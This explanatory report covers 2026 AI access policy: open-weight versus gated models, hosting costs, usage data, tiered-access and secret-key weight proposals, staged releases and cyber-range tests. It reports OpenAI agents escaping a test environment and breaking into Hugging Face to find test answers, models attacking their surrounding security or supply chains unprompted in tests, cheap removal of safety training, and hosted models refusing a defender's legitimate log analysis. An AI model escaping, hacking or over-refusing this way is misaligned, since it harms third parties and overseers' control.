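| Resources | The developer's supply of computers and engineers | Hardware, electricity and skill, which the user must now find |

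The hospital software firm from the earlier examples would not need permission to use GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) published the model in June 2026. According to Forkast, it has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Some other licences forbid particular uses, but these restrictions are unlikely to deter criminals.

The firm's customers may impose stricter limits than the licence does. A public hospital could refuse software written with a Chinese model, much as some governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices. The US government had not settled its own position by August, when Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on a White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Limits on using Chinese models were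 still being negotiated in a separate dispute over access and procurement.

Users who download a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals trained into it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred training examples. These experiments used old models, but the method still applies to any model whose weights a user can retrain. A safety test of the published version therefore reveals little about modified copies.

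Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a host instead of downloading them. The host receives every prompt and can store, filter or refuse it. A host's customers are in a similar position to Anthropic's, except that they can change hosts without changing models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

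### A count of users for an open-weight model

The earlier formula, U = N × e × p × t × r, also applies to an open-weight model if p is redefined. Nobody has to apply for access, so p becomes the share of eligible teams that can get the model running. This example uses the same 10,000 security teams as before, again with invented numbers, and assumes that they can either run the model themselves or rent it from a host.

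| Step | Run it themselves | Teams left | Rent it from a host | Teams left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be users (N) | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Licence and employer allow it (e) | 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Can get it running (p) | 0.2 | 1,800 | 0.8 | 7,200 |
| Accept the supplier and the logging (t) | 0.8 | 1,440 | 0.5 | 3,600 |
| Model and host allow the work (r) | 0.9 | 1,296 | 0.9 | 3,240 |

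The gated model in the first example ended up with 1,080 teams, fewer than the open-weight model reaches through either self-hosting or renting. Self-hosting loses most of its users at the hardware step, while renting loses them over the terms. The two open-weight totals can't be added because many teams could do either.

The formula also leaves out whether the model is capable enough. A team that needs an exploit for a difficult flaw gains little from a model that accepts the request but can't produce a working exploit. If the open-weight model could do the job for only a third of the 3,240 teams that rent it, it would serve 1,080 teams, the same number as the gated model.

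If half of the eligible teams had customers whose procurement rules ban Chinese models, e would fall to 0.45 and both totals would halve, even though anyone could still download the file.

### The price of running a leading model

The graphics processors (GPUs) running an open-weight model have to hold all of its weights in memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, but the rest still has to be loaded.

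Solaiman and colleagues give a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. The number of GPUs is then:

GPUs = (number of weights × bytes per weight × 1.2) ÷ memory per GPU, rounded up

The estimates below cover only the GPUs and use Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025. GPU prices change a lot, so the estimates are a rough guide to costs in late 2026.

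| Precision | Size of the weights | Memory needed | H200s | Cost of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 1,488 GB | 1,786 GB | 13 | $416,000 |
| 8 bits per weight | 744 GB | 893 GB | 7 | $224,000 |
| 4 bits per weight | 372 GB | 446 GB | 4 | $128,000 |

Lower precision saves money but can make the answers worse. A firm that chose 8-bit precision would probably buy a standard server with eight GPUs, paying $256,000 for the GPUs plus the price of the server. Solaiman and colleagues reached the same figure for DeepSeek v3 in early 2025, also with eight H200s. A model with a trillion weights would need nine GPUs at this precision, one more than the server holds.

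Longer prompts require more memory. Llama 3.1 needed another 123 GB to keep track of the text at its maximum prompt length. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's account of its July break-in described a cheaper setup, writing that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2. This is plausible for a heavily compressed copy, though it would probably be slow.

Whether buying a server makes sense depends on how heavily it is used. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access, and open-source surged 30%*, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June. Fable 5.2 costs $40. For $256,000, a firm could buy about 6.4 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 or 74 billion from DeepSeek. If its own server produced 2,000 tokens a second, an invented speed, it would take 37 days to produce the first amount and 14 months to produce the second. This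 assumes the server runs continuously at full speed, and leaves out the cost of electricity, staff and input tokens.

Few firms other than hosts can keep a server that busy. A small company that only wants cheaper answers should usually rent an open-weight model from a host. Self-hosting is easier to justify if the company also needs privacy or a model that won't change. Renting can still save a lot of money. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reports that some companies have run up bills of hundreds of millions of dollars on closed models, and that companies with massive bills have started to ration use.

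### Why closed models kept most of the use in 2025

If open-weight models were nearly as good as closed ones and much cheaper, most people should have been using them. To find out whether people did use them, Nagle and Yue combined daily data from OpenRouter for May to September 2025 with the models' scores on standard tests.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In one week of September, Anthropic earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the open developer with the highest revenue, earned $76,000.

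The researchers then checked whether each closed model had an open alternative that was cheaper and did at least as well on the tests, and simulated all users switching to it where one existed. Switching would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. When they scaled this up to the whole market, their preferred estimate was $24.8 billion.

The large figure should be treated with some caution because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The estimate also assumes that models with equivalent prices and test scores are equivalent overall, which may not be true. For example, a bank that pays more for Claude because its lawyers have already approved Anthropic's contract isn't wasting the difference. Nagle and Yue accept this and suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand, or reluctance to use foreign models might explain the choices, but they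 could not separate these explanations with their data. Scores on a science test may also be a poor guide to how well a model does a long coding job, in which case some of the choices counted as bad were reasonable.

Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist who analysed OpenRouter's data that December, likewise found that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. Companies kept paying for closed models for their most important work and used open ones where cost mattered more.

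### Newer figures

By the middle of 2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put their share of tokens at 69.1%, counting only tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports that the seven most used models on the service in July were all open-weight.

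Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes data on spending as well as volume. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that open-weight models grew from 11% of tokens in April to 36% in July, when they accounted for 8.6% of spending. Anthropic had 30% of the tokens and 65% of the spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on one day in late August.

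Most of the growth in volume came from very cheap work. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens in July at about a sixteenth of the average price. Vercel concluded that buyers first decide how good a model the task needs and then look for a low price among models that good, so DeepSeek and Claude Opus were never really competing. The growth in spending came almost entirely from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. Customers were starting to pay substantial amounts for open-weight models to do work that closed models used to do.

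The gap is smaller in surveys than in the gateway data. In May 2026, the research company SlashData and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, surveyed more than 950 developers. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the open-model users had an open model running in a finished product, while 63% of the closed-model users had a closed one. This means about 40% of the developers adding AI had an open model in a finished product, and 45% had a closed one.

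Company size mattered mainly for closed models. Their production rate rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. Developers reported trouble with deploying, scaling and maintaining open models. Large companies should be better able to handle these problems, but they may find it easier to buy a service with a contract and a support line.

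Each of these measures misses something important:

- **Token shares** cover only the prompts that pass through one gateway. They leave out chat subscriptions, direct contracts with developers, and every model that a firm runs on its own machines. OpenRouter was handling about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's own API had averaged 8.6 trillion in October.
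- **Spending** understates open-weight use, because a firm that runs its own copy pays nobody per token. Vercel also counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so it misses open-weight models from anyone else.
- **Downloads** measure interest better than use. One download can serve a whole company for a year, and an automated test can fetch the same file many times in a day. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open models, uses many different measures in its own review of activity there.
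- **Surveys** count developers and companies, however much or little they use a model. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model at all, by Constellation Research's account, although these models had 29% of the tokens across the gateway.

Summaries can also mix figures from different periods. Mozilla said in July 2026 that open models power about a third of AI use and capture 4% of the revenue. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for summer 2025, and a third was the share of open-weight models on OpenRouter late that year, so both numbers may describe an earlier market.

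Open-weight use has clearly grown very fast among developers who can switch models easily, but its share of all AI use is much less certain. The gateway figures don't measure self-hosting, which is possible only when a model's weights are published. When developers use a gateway, someone else runs the model and could keep a log.

Open models can be heavily used without making their developers rich. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the closed developers will become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, and that open models will create more value in total but spread it across many firms.

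### The attack logs that hosted models refused

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model for urgent work after AI agents broke into part of its systems between July 9 and 13. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker. They needed to know which passwords and keys the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

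*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, left the company.

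This is the clearest public case of safeguards stopping a legitimate defender at a bad moment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that an American company came to depend on a Chinese model even though it had tried American ones. Anthropic had tightened Fable's cybersecurity safeguards only a couple of weeks earlier, which probably made matters worse.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against controlled access in general. Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes that loosened the safeguards for approved defenders. Hugging Face doesn't mention whether it had applied to either, and a company under attack can't wait several days for a decision. Approval arranged in advance might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have kept the stolen credentials in house, which Hugging Face considered a second advantage of running the model itself.

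Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had some interest in telling the story this way, but its conclusion was moderate. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it. That is good advice for a company with spare GPUs, but a small hospital software firm would find it easier to get a developer's approval or arrange hosting in advance.

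### Arguments for openness

Firms that hold a model's weights don't depend on one supplier's decisions. Fable 5 customers lost the model overnight in June, while anyone running GLM-5.2 could have carried on. In Vercel's data, Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level after the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. The model had been out for only three days before the suspension, so most teams had never had a chance to try it, and the high share of new teams is weak evidence that the original customers left in anger.

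Open weights make a firm independent of the developer only while the current model stays useful, because the firm still needs somebody to publish the next one. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the developer. Developers seem to publish in the hope of longer-term gains, and they may stop if those gains don't arrive.

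Privacy is another reason to run a model locally, since a supplier that never receives a prompt cannot leak it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy alongside security and the ability to inspect and modify a model. Defenders of hosted models can answer that customers can now keep the stored records in their own cloud, and that a specialist may protect a server better than a small firm would. That is a fair answer for most businesses, but a law firm whose clients forbid any outside processing would still need its own copy of the model.

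Open-weight release also benefits researchers, who can inspect the model, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Hosted models often change or disappear. A developer can let outside researchers examine a closed model closely, as OpenAI has begun to do, and this may be enough for a safety audit. But the developer chooses whom to invite and is unlikely to include a student with an odd idea, even though some useful findings come from such people.

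### Arguments for control

The main argument for hosting a model is that the developer can see misuse and act on it. Toh and Jain point out that this is impossible with a downloaded copy.

An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can use an open-weight model. Monitoring a hosted model therefore prevents serious harm only to the extent that the model can do dangerous things that open-weight models can't. This objection to relying on monitoring is strong only when open-weight models are nearly as capable as the hosted one. It also assumes that attackers are well informed, but many criminals use whatever is convenient, and some of them get caught.

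Controlled access lets a developer correct a model for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable in late June. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in published weights can release a better version, but it can't make anyone install it, and the people it worries about most are the least likely to install it. Open weights do have an advantage for users who would rather avoid these corrections, such as programmers whose harmless work the new classifier interrupted.

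The power to withdraw a model is valuable if the model turns out to be dangerous. It also made the June suspension possible. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the most capable models also concentrates power in fewer hands.

In 2024, the NTIA, a US government agency, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor open models and act if their capabilities grew. Open models have become much more capable since then, so the finding is now weak evidence for either side. The case for control gets stronger as models become more dangerous, while the privacy and independence that open weights offer matter about as much as before. Arguing about a particular model is therefore more useful than arguing about openness in general.

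### Reports that China may restrict its models

The supply of leading open-weight models depends heavily on China. On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities, including the Ministry of Commerce, had spent the past month discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) linked the talks to national security and to Chinese concern about American models such as Mythos. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) added that the talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released.

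The reported limits were not formal policy. *China May Be Putting an Export Gate on Its Most Powerful AI* (2026) repeats Reuters' caveats that any limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Neither the ministries nor the companies had confirmed the report. Moonshot released Kimi K3 nine days after the report, so the talks did not immediately stop open-weight releases.

*Thought for the week*, a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, interprets the discussions as a move towards "selective openness", in which Beijing would let companies keep publishing models that are good enough for most purposes, but not their best ones. People who have already downloaded GLM-5.2 would keep it under such a rule, but they might not get a successor. Firms that chose open weights to avoid depending on an American supplier would then find that their access to newer models had depended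 on Chinese policy.

### Access matched to capability

Toh and Jain propose that access should narrow as a model becomes more dangerous. Their scheme, dated September 2026, has three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers small models for students and the public. Developers can publish the weights, and people can use them anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable models for research and business. Users register and prove who they are, and the rules tighten as capability rises. Some of these models may be open-weight.
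- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations can use them, through a host that keeps records, and nobody publishes the weights.

Earlier schemes, such as Solaiman's gradient and Shevlane's structured access, describe choices a developer makes about its own model. Under this scheme, a regulator or a national AI safety institute would decide who may use what.

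The regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability, how far it acts without supervision, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

For example, a modest model that scores 1 for capability but 3 for its field, because it helps control a power grid, would be in the top tier. A developer therefore can't escape the rules by describing a powerful model as educational.

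A second formula, X ≤ B, caps how widely anyone may offer a system. X runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download), and the cap B has to fall as capability, autonomy or possible consequences rise. Toh and Jain don't give any values for B, so two regulators could accept their principle and all of the mathematics and still disagree about whether to allow GLM-5.2.

Autonomy is especially hard to assess in open-weight models. When a developer submits a system, a regulator can rate how independently it acts, but anyone who downloads the weights can build them into an agent that runs unsupervised for days. The regulator would have to guess how people will use the model or treat nearly every capable model as an agent already.

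Toh and Jain acknowledge that the scheme would make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive but wouldn't end it, because weights leak and developers in some countries will publish models regardless of the rules. They also acknowledge that, with so many of the leading open-weight developers in China, an American or European regulator acting alone would have little influence over the most important models. If the scheme did work everywhere, a company in Hugging Face's position would need approval to use a frontier model before an attack, because there might be no comparable model to download.

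### Published weights with a secret key

The other proposal is to build access control into the model file. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained what they call tiered language models, which behave normally for the public but gain extra abilities when someone applies a secret key.

Earlier attempts trained a model to hide an ability unless a password appeared in the prompt. This is fairly easy to defeat, because an attacker can retrain the model on a few examples of the hidden behaviour and never needs the password. The new key works on the weights themselves, as a list of parts of the network that have to swap places. Training goes as follows:

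1. The developer picks about 5% of the weights, in small units spread across the network's layers, and makes a random key that pairs units in different layers.
2. It trains the model on ordinary text in both arrangements, with and without the swaps. The 5% learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the rest of the weights learn from both. The public version therefore learns to manage without relying much on the 5%.
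3. It then freezes the other 95% and trains the 5% on the restricted material, using only the keyed arrangement.
4. It publishes the weights and gives the key to approved users.

The third step could damage the public version, which still contains the 5% in their unswapped positions. To prevent this, the training minimises two quantities at once:

L = L_private + β × R

L_private is the keyed version's error on the restricted material, and R measures how far the public version's predictions have drifted since before this step. A larger β protects the public version more.

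El Feghali and colleagues tested the method on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones, because models this small have no dangerous skills to hide. In one test, the keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version didn't improve at it. In another, the keyed version learned to follow instructions and won more than 85% of comparisons in a standard test, against about 15% for the public version. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key but could recall none without it.

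The method requires little extra computation or storage. Training the keyed arrangement on only every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation, and the smaller model needed roughly 6% more steps to match an ordinary one on public text. The key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes.

The researchers then attacked their own model. They retrained the public version on half of the biographies to try to recover the other half, but recovered none of it. They also tried incomplete keys, which revealed almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of the entries. In a third attack, they tried to locate the 5% from the size of the weights. This partly worked because training leaves a detectable trace, but finding the right units does not reveal how to pair them.

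These results are promising, but the test models were very small. GLM-5.2 is more than a thousand times larger than the bigger one, and an ability such as writing exploits may not separate from general coding as cleanly as Spanish does from English. El Feghali and colleagues have not proved mathematically that the key is secure, and they expect that a determined attacker with more computing power could try cleverer searches.

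The key hides what the developer added, but it does not stop others from training the same material into the public version. In the biography test, the attackers easily taught the public version the half of the biographies that they already had. Somebody with a good collection of exploits could likewise train the public version on it.

The key restores only one of the controls that hosting provides, the developer's ability to decide who gets access. Approved users then run the model privately, with no outside logs or classifiers. If one of them posts the key online, everyone who has downloaded the weights can use the restricted abilities, and the developer can't change the key for copies already released. By contrast, a host could cancel a customer's leaked password the same day.

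## How access widens and narrows over time

Developers withheld models and released them later well before Project Glasswing. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs of plausible text, but published only the smallest of its four sizes. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest on November 5.

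By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and outside researchers had studied how convincing the generated text was and how easily software could detect it. The findings weren't all reassuring, since OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own version of the largest model in August, so people could already download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding.

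OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it opened an API to approved users and put other developers on a waiting list. It argued that it could respond to misuse more easily if it hosted the model, and that few people had the hardware to run it themselves. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in supported countries in November 2021, saying better safeguards made this possible. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had let anyone sign up for a model of similar size in August 2021, which may also have influenced OpenAI's decision.

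### Mythos from April to November

Anthropic opened Mythos faster than OpenAI had opened GPT-3, and in more steps.

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| June 9 | 63 | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards; Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | 66 | Anthropic suspends both models after the export control letter |
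| July 1 | 85 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| August 21 | 136 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| August 31 | 146 | The public gets Fable 5.1; a small set of vetted organisations gets Mythos 5.1 |
| October 6 | 182 | Security teams and individuals can apply for Mythos |
| November 9 | 216 | The public gets Fable 5.2; vetted defenders and life scientists get Mythos 5.2 |

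The dates given for versions 5.1 and 5.2 are the dates Anthropic designated them as Covered Models, and may differ from the launch dates by a day or so.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recounts that Fortune reported the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. At the April launch, Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had new safeguards. It kept to this plan, releasing a successor with safeguards to the public but never the Preview itself.

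On June 2, Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it wanted for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, but a week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic has said that such safeguards must be both strong and precise, which probably explains the decision. Fable's classifiers were strong but not precise, so Anthropic released the model without its most advanced cybersecurity skills and left the harder problem of precision for later.

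Some of the later steps took longer than Anthropic had suggested. At the June launch, Anthropic intended to open Mythos 5 to a broader trusted access programme "soon", but applicants waited about four months. The suspension accounts for less than three weeks of that wait. In August, Anthropic promised the expansion "in the coming weeks", and it took just over six weeks.

### Falling prices

Price also affects who can use a model. Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. The price fell to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 in June, and to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 in November, a total drop of 68% in seven months. The faster version of Mythos 5.2, at $16 and $80, also costs less than the Preview did.

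Suppose a full check of the hospital software firm's code takes 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. It would have cost $750 with the Preview and would cost $240 with Mythos 5.2. The real saving could be larger or smaller, because a newer model may need a different number of tokens for the same job.

Even $240 might be too much for volunteers who maintain free software. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. The fund is starting with a few large grants, so most maintainers won't benefit directly for some time.

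### OpenAI's parallel releases

OpenAI usually released a general model with safeguards and offered approved defenders looser safeguards or a specialist version, rather than starting by keeping a whole model from the public.

| Date in 2026 | Public model | Extra access for approved defenders |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Identity checks for cybersecurity work; more permissive models by invitation |
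| April 14 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5, released two weeks earlier | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | The Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak; GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, within days of its release to a limited set of organisations | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduced refusals through Red |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that the company began the February pilot partly because it expected other developers to make many cyber-capable models broadly available soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's best tools first. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) continued this approach in May.

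Astra was the first model to interrupt this pattern. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
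- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, after the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. The release began two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5. Anyone with access could use it to review code and write patches, but it refused to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw.

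OpenAI planned to extend the advanced work to Daybreak Blue after the first testers, but Blue alone still leaves Astra's standard safeguards on. OpenAI may have changed its plan or may be taking longer than expected. Either way, fewer defenders can use the model's advanced skills than the September announcement suggested.

In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developer intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

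### Safeguards and the model's own conduct

Developers most often cite better safeguards as the reason for widening access, and some evidence suggests that these safeguards matter. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the test and wanted to release the model, so the result is better evidence of improvement than of how well Astra would resist a patient attacker.

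The concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because the model might cause harm without a malicious user. Identity checks do not address that risk, since a model that attacks systems without being told to is dangerous even when the user is a reputable bank, and even within the developer before anyone else has access.

OpenAI took this risk more seriously after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI still required it to pass a test based on the incident. The test gave the model a very hard or impossible task and checked whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of the tests when OpenAI turned off its safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

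On September 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less comforting result from simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right, since a model may have learned to respect one kind of boundary and not another. But they make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model without knowing which tests the company had in mind.

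An incident can therefore delay models that were not involved in it. This is reasonable if those models share the training methods or computer systems that caused the problem, as OpenAI seems to have thought. But customers can't easily tell such a delay from one caused by an ordinary engineering problem.

### Rivals and customers

A rival's release weakens the case for holding a model back. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 was on par with the Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed.

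The benchmark results give fair reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because the public got GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and victims can take months to discover an attack. If every rival also uses good safeguards, attackers still can't get the dangerous capability from any of them. A comparable rival then affects the developer's commercial position much more than the security risk, while a rival without safeguards affects both.

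Customers mostly push for looser terms. Axios linked OpenAI's more permissive cybersecurity models to defenders' difficulties with refusals, and Anthropic relaxed its storage rule after businesses objected. Customers who want tighter terms, such as a hospital that fears attackers will use the same model, have less influence because they are asking the developer to turn away other paying customers.

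### The White House's objection

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the first 50, and the White House reportedly objected. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report of April 29. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites Bloomberg, which quoted an unnamed administration official. The many articles on the subject seem to be based on the Journal and Bloomberg reports.

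Officials worried about both security and computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and its new deals with suppliers would take time to help. Government agencies such as the National Security Agency were already using Mythos, and officials presumably did not want 70 new customers to slow it down for those agencies.

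In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government. It did not deny the objection, so the reports of it are probably accurate.

The objection may have delayed the expansion by about five weeks and changed who was on the list, but it did not block it or keep the programme small. Neither report led to any known legal order. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, twice as many as it had reportedly proposed, and said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand.

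The dispute over capacity is harder to settle. A week after the expansion, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, which must have required far more computing power than serving 70 companies would have. This suggests that capacity was not a serious limit by June. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was right in April, because the company may have added capacity in the meantime. Mythos 5 may also have been cheaper to run than the Preview, which would fit the price cut.

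In April, the government could only object. By late June, it had shown that it could suspend a model by letter, and Anthropic now reviews applications for its highest tier with US officials, so a similar objection today would carry much more weight.

### What the UK tests measured

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its tests in April and December 2026 give the best public evidence of how fast the most capable models improved.

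The range in April was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with about 20 machines, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

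Those results came from a weakly defended network with vulnerabilities planted for the model to find. For December, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

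| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The change from 3 in 10 to 12 in 12 is not a rate of progress, because the ranges are different and AISI has not published a result for any Mythos model on Zero Energy. The comparison between OpenAI's own models is cleaner because they were tested on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model in August, failed every time. The next generation arrived in September and succeeded in every completed run. By November, a further version succeeded in about a third of the time and at about 40% of the cost.

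The evaluation company Irregular also found a large, though less absolute, jump between the first two models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate for finding unknown flaws in real systems rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody defended the network during the test. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra could not expect the same help, and a company with alert security staff might well have stopped the attack. The results are relevant here because they show what developers are restricting, but they do not show what an attacker with a normal account can do.

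### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that did as well, and compare the release dates:

G = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the longer attack in The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

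AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates vary with the test.

| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
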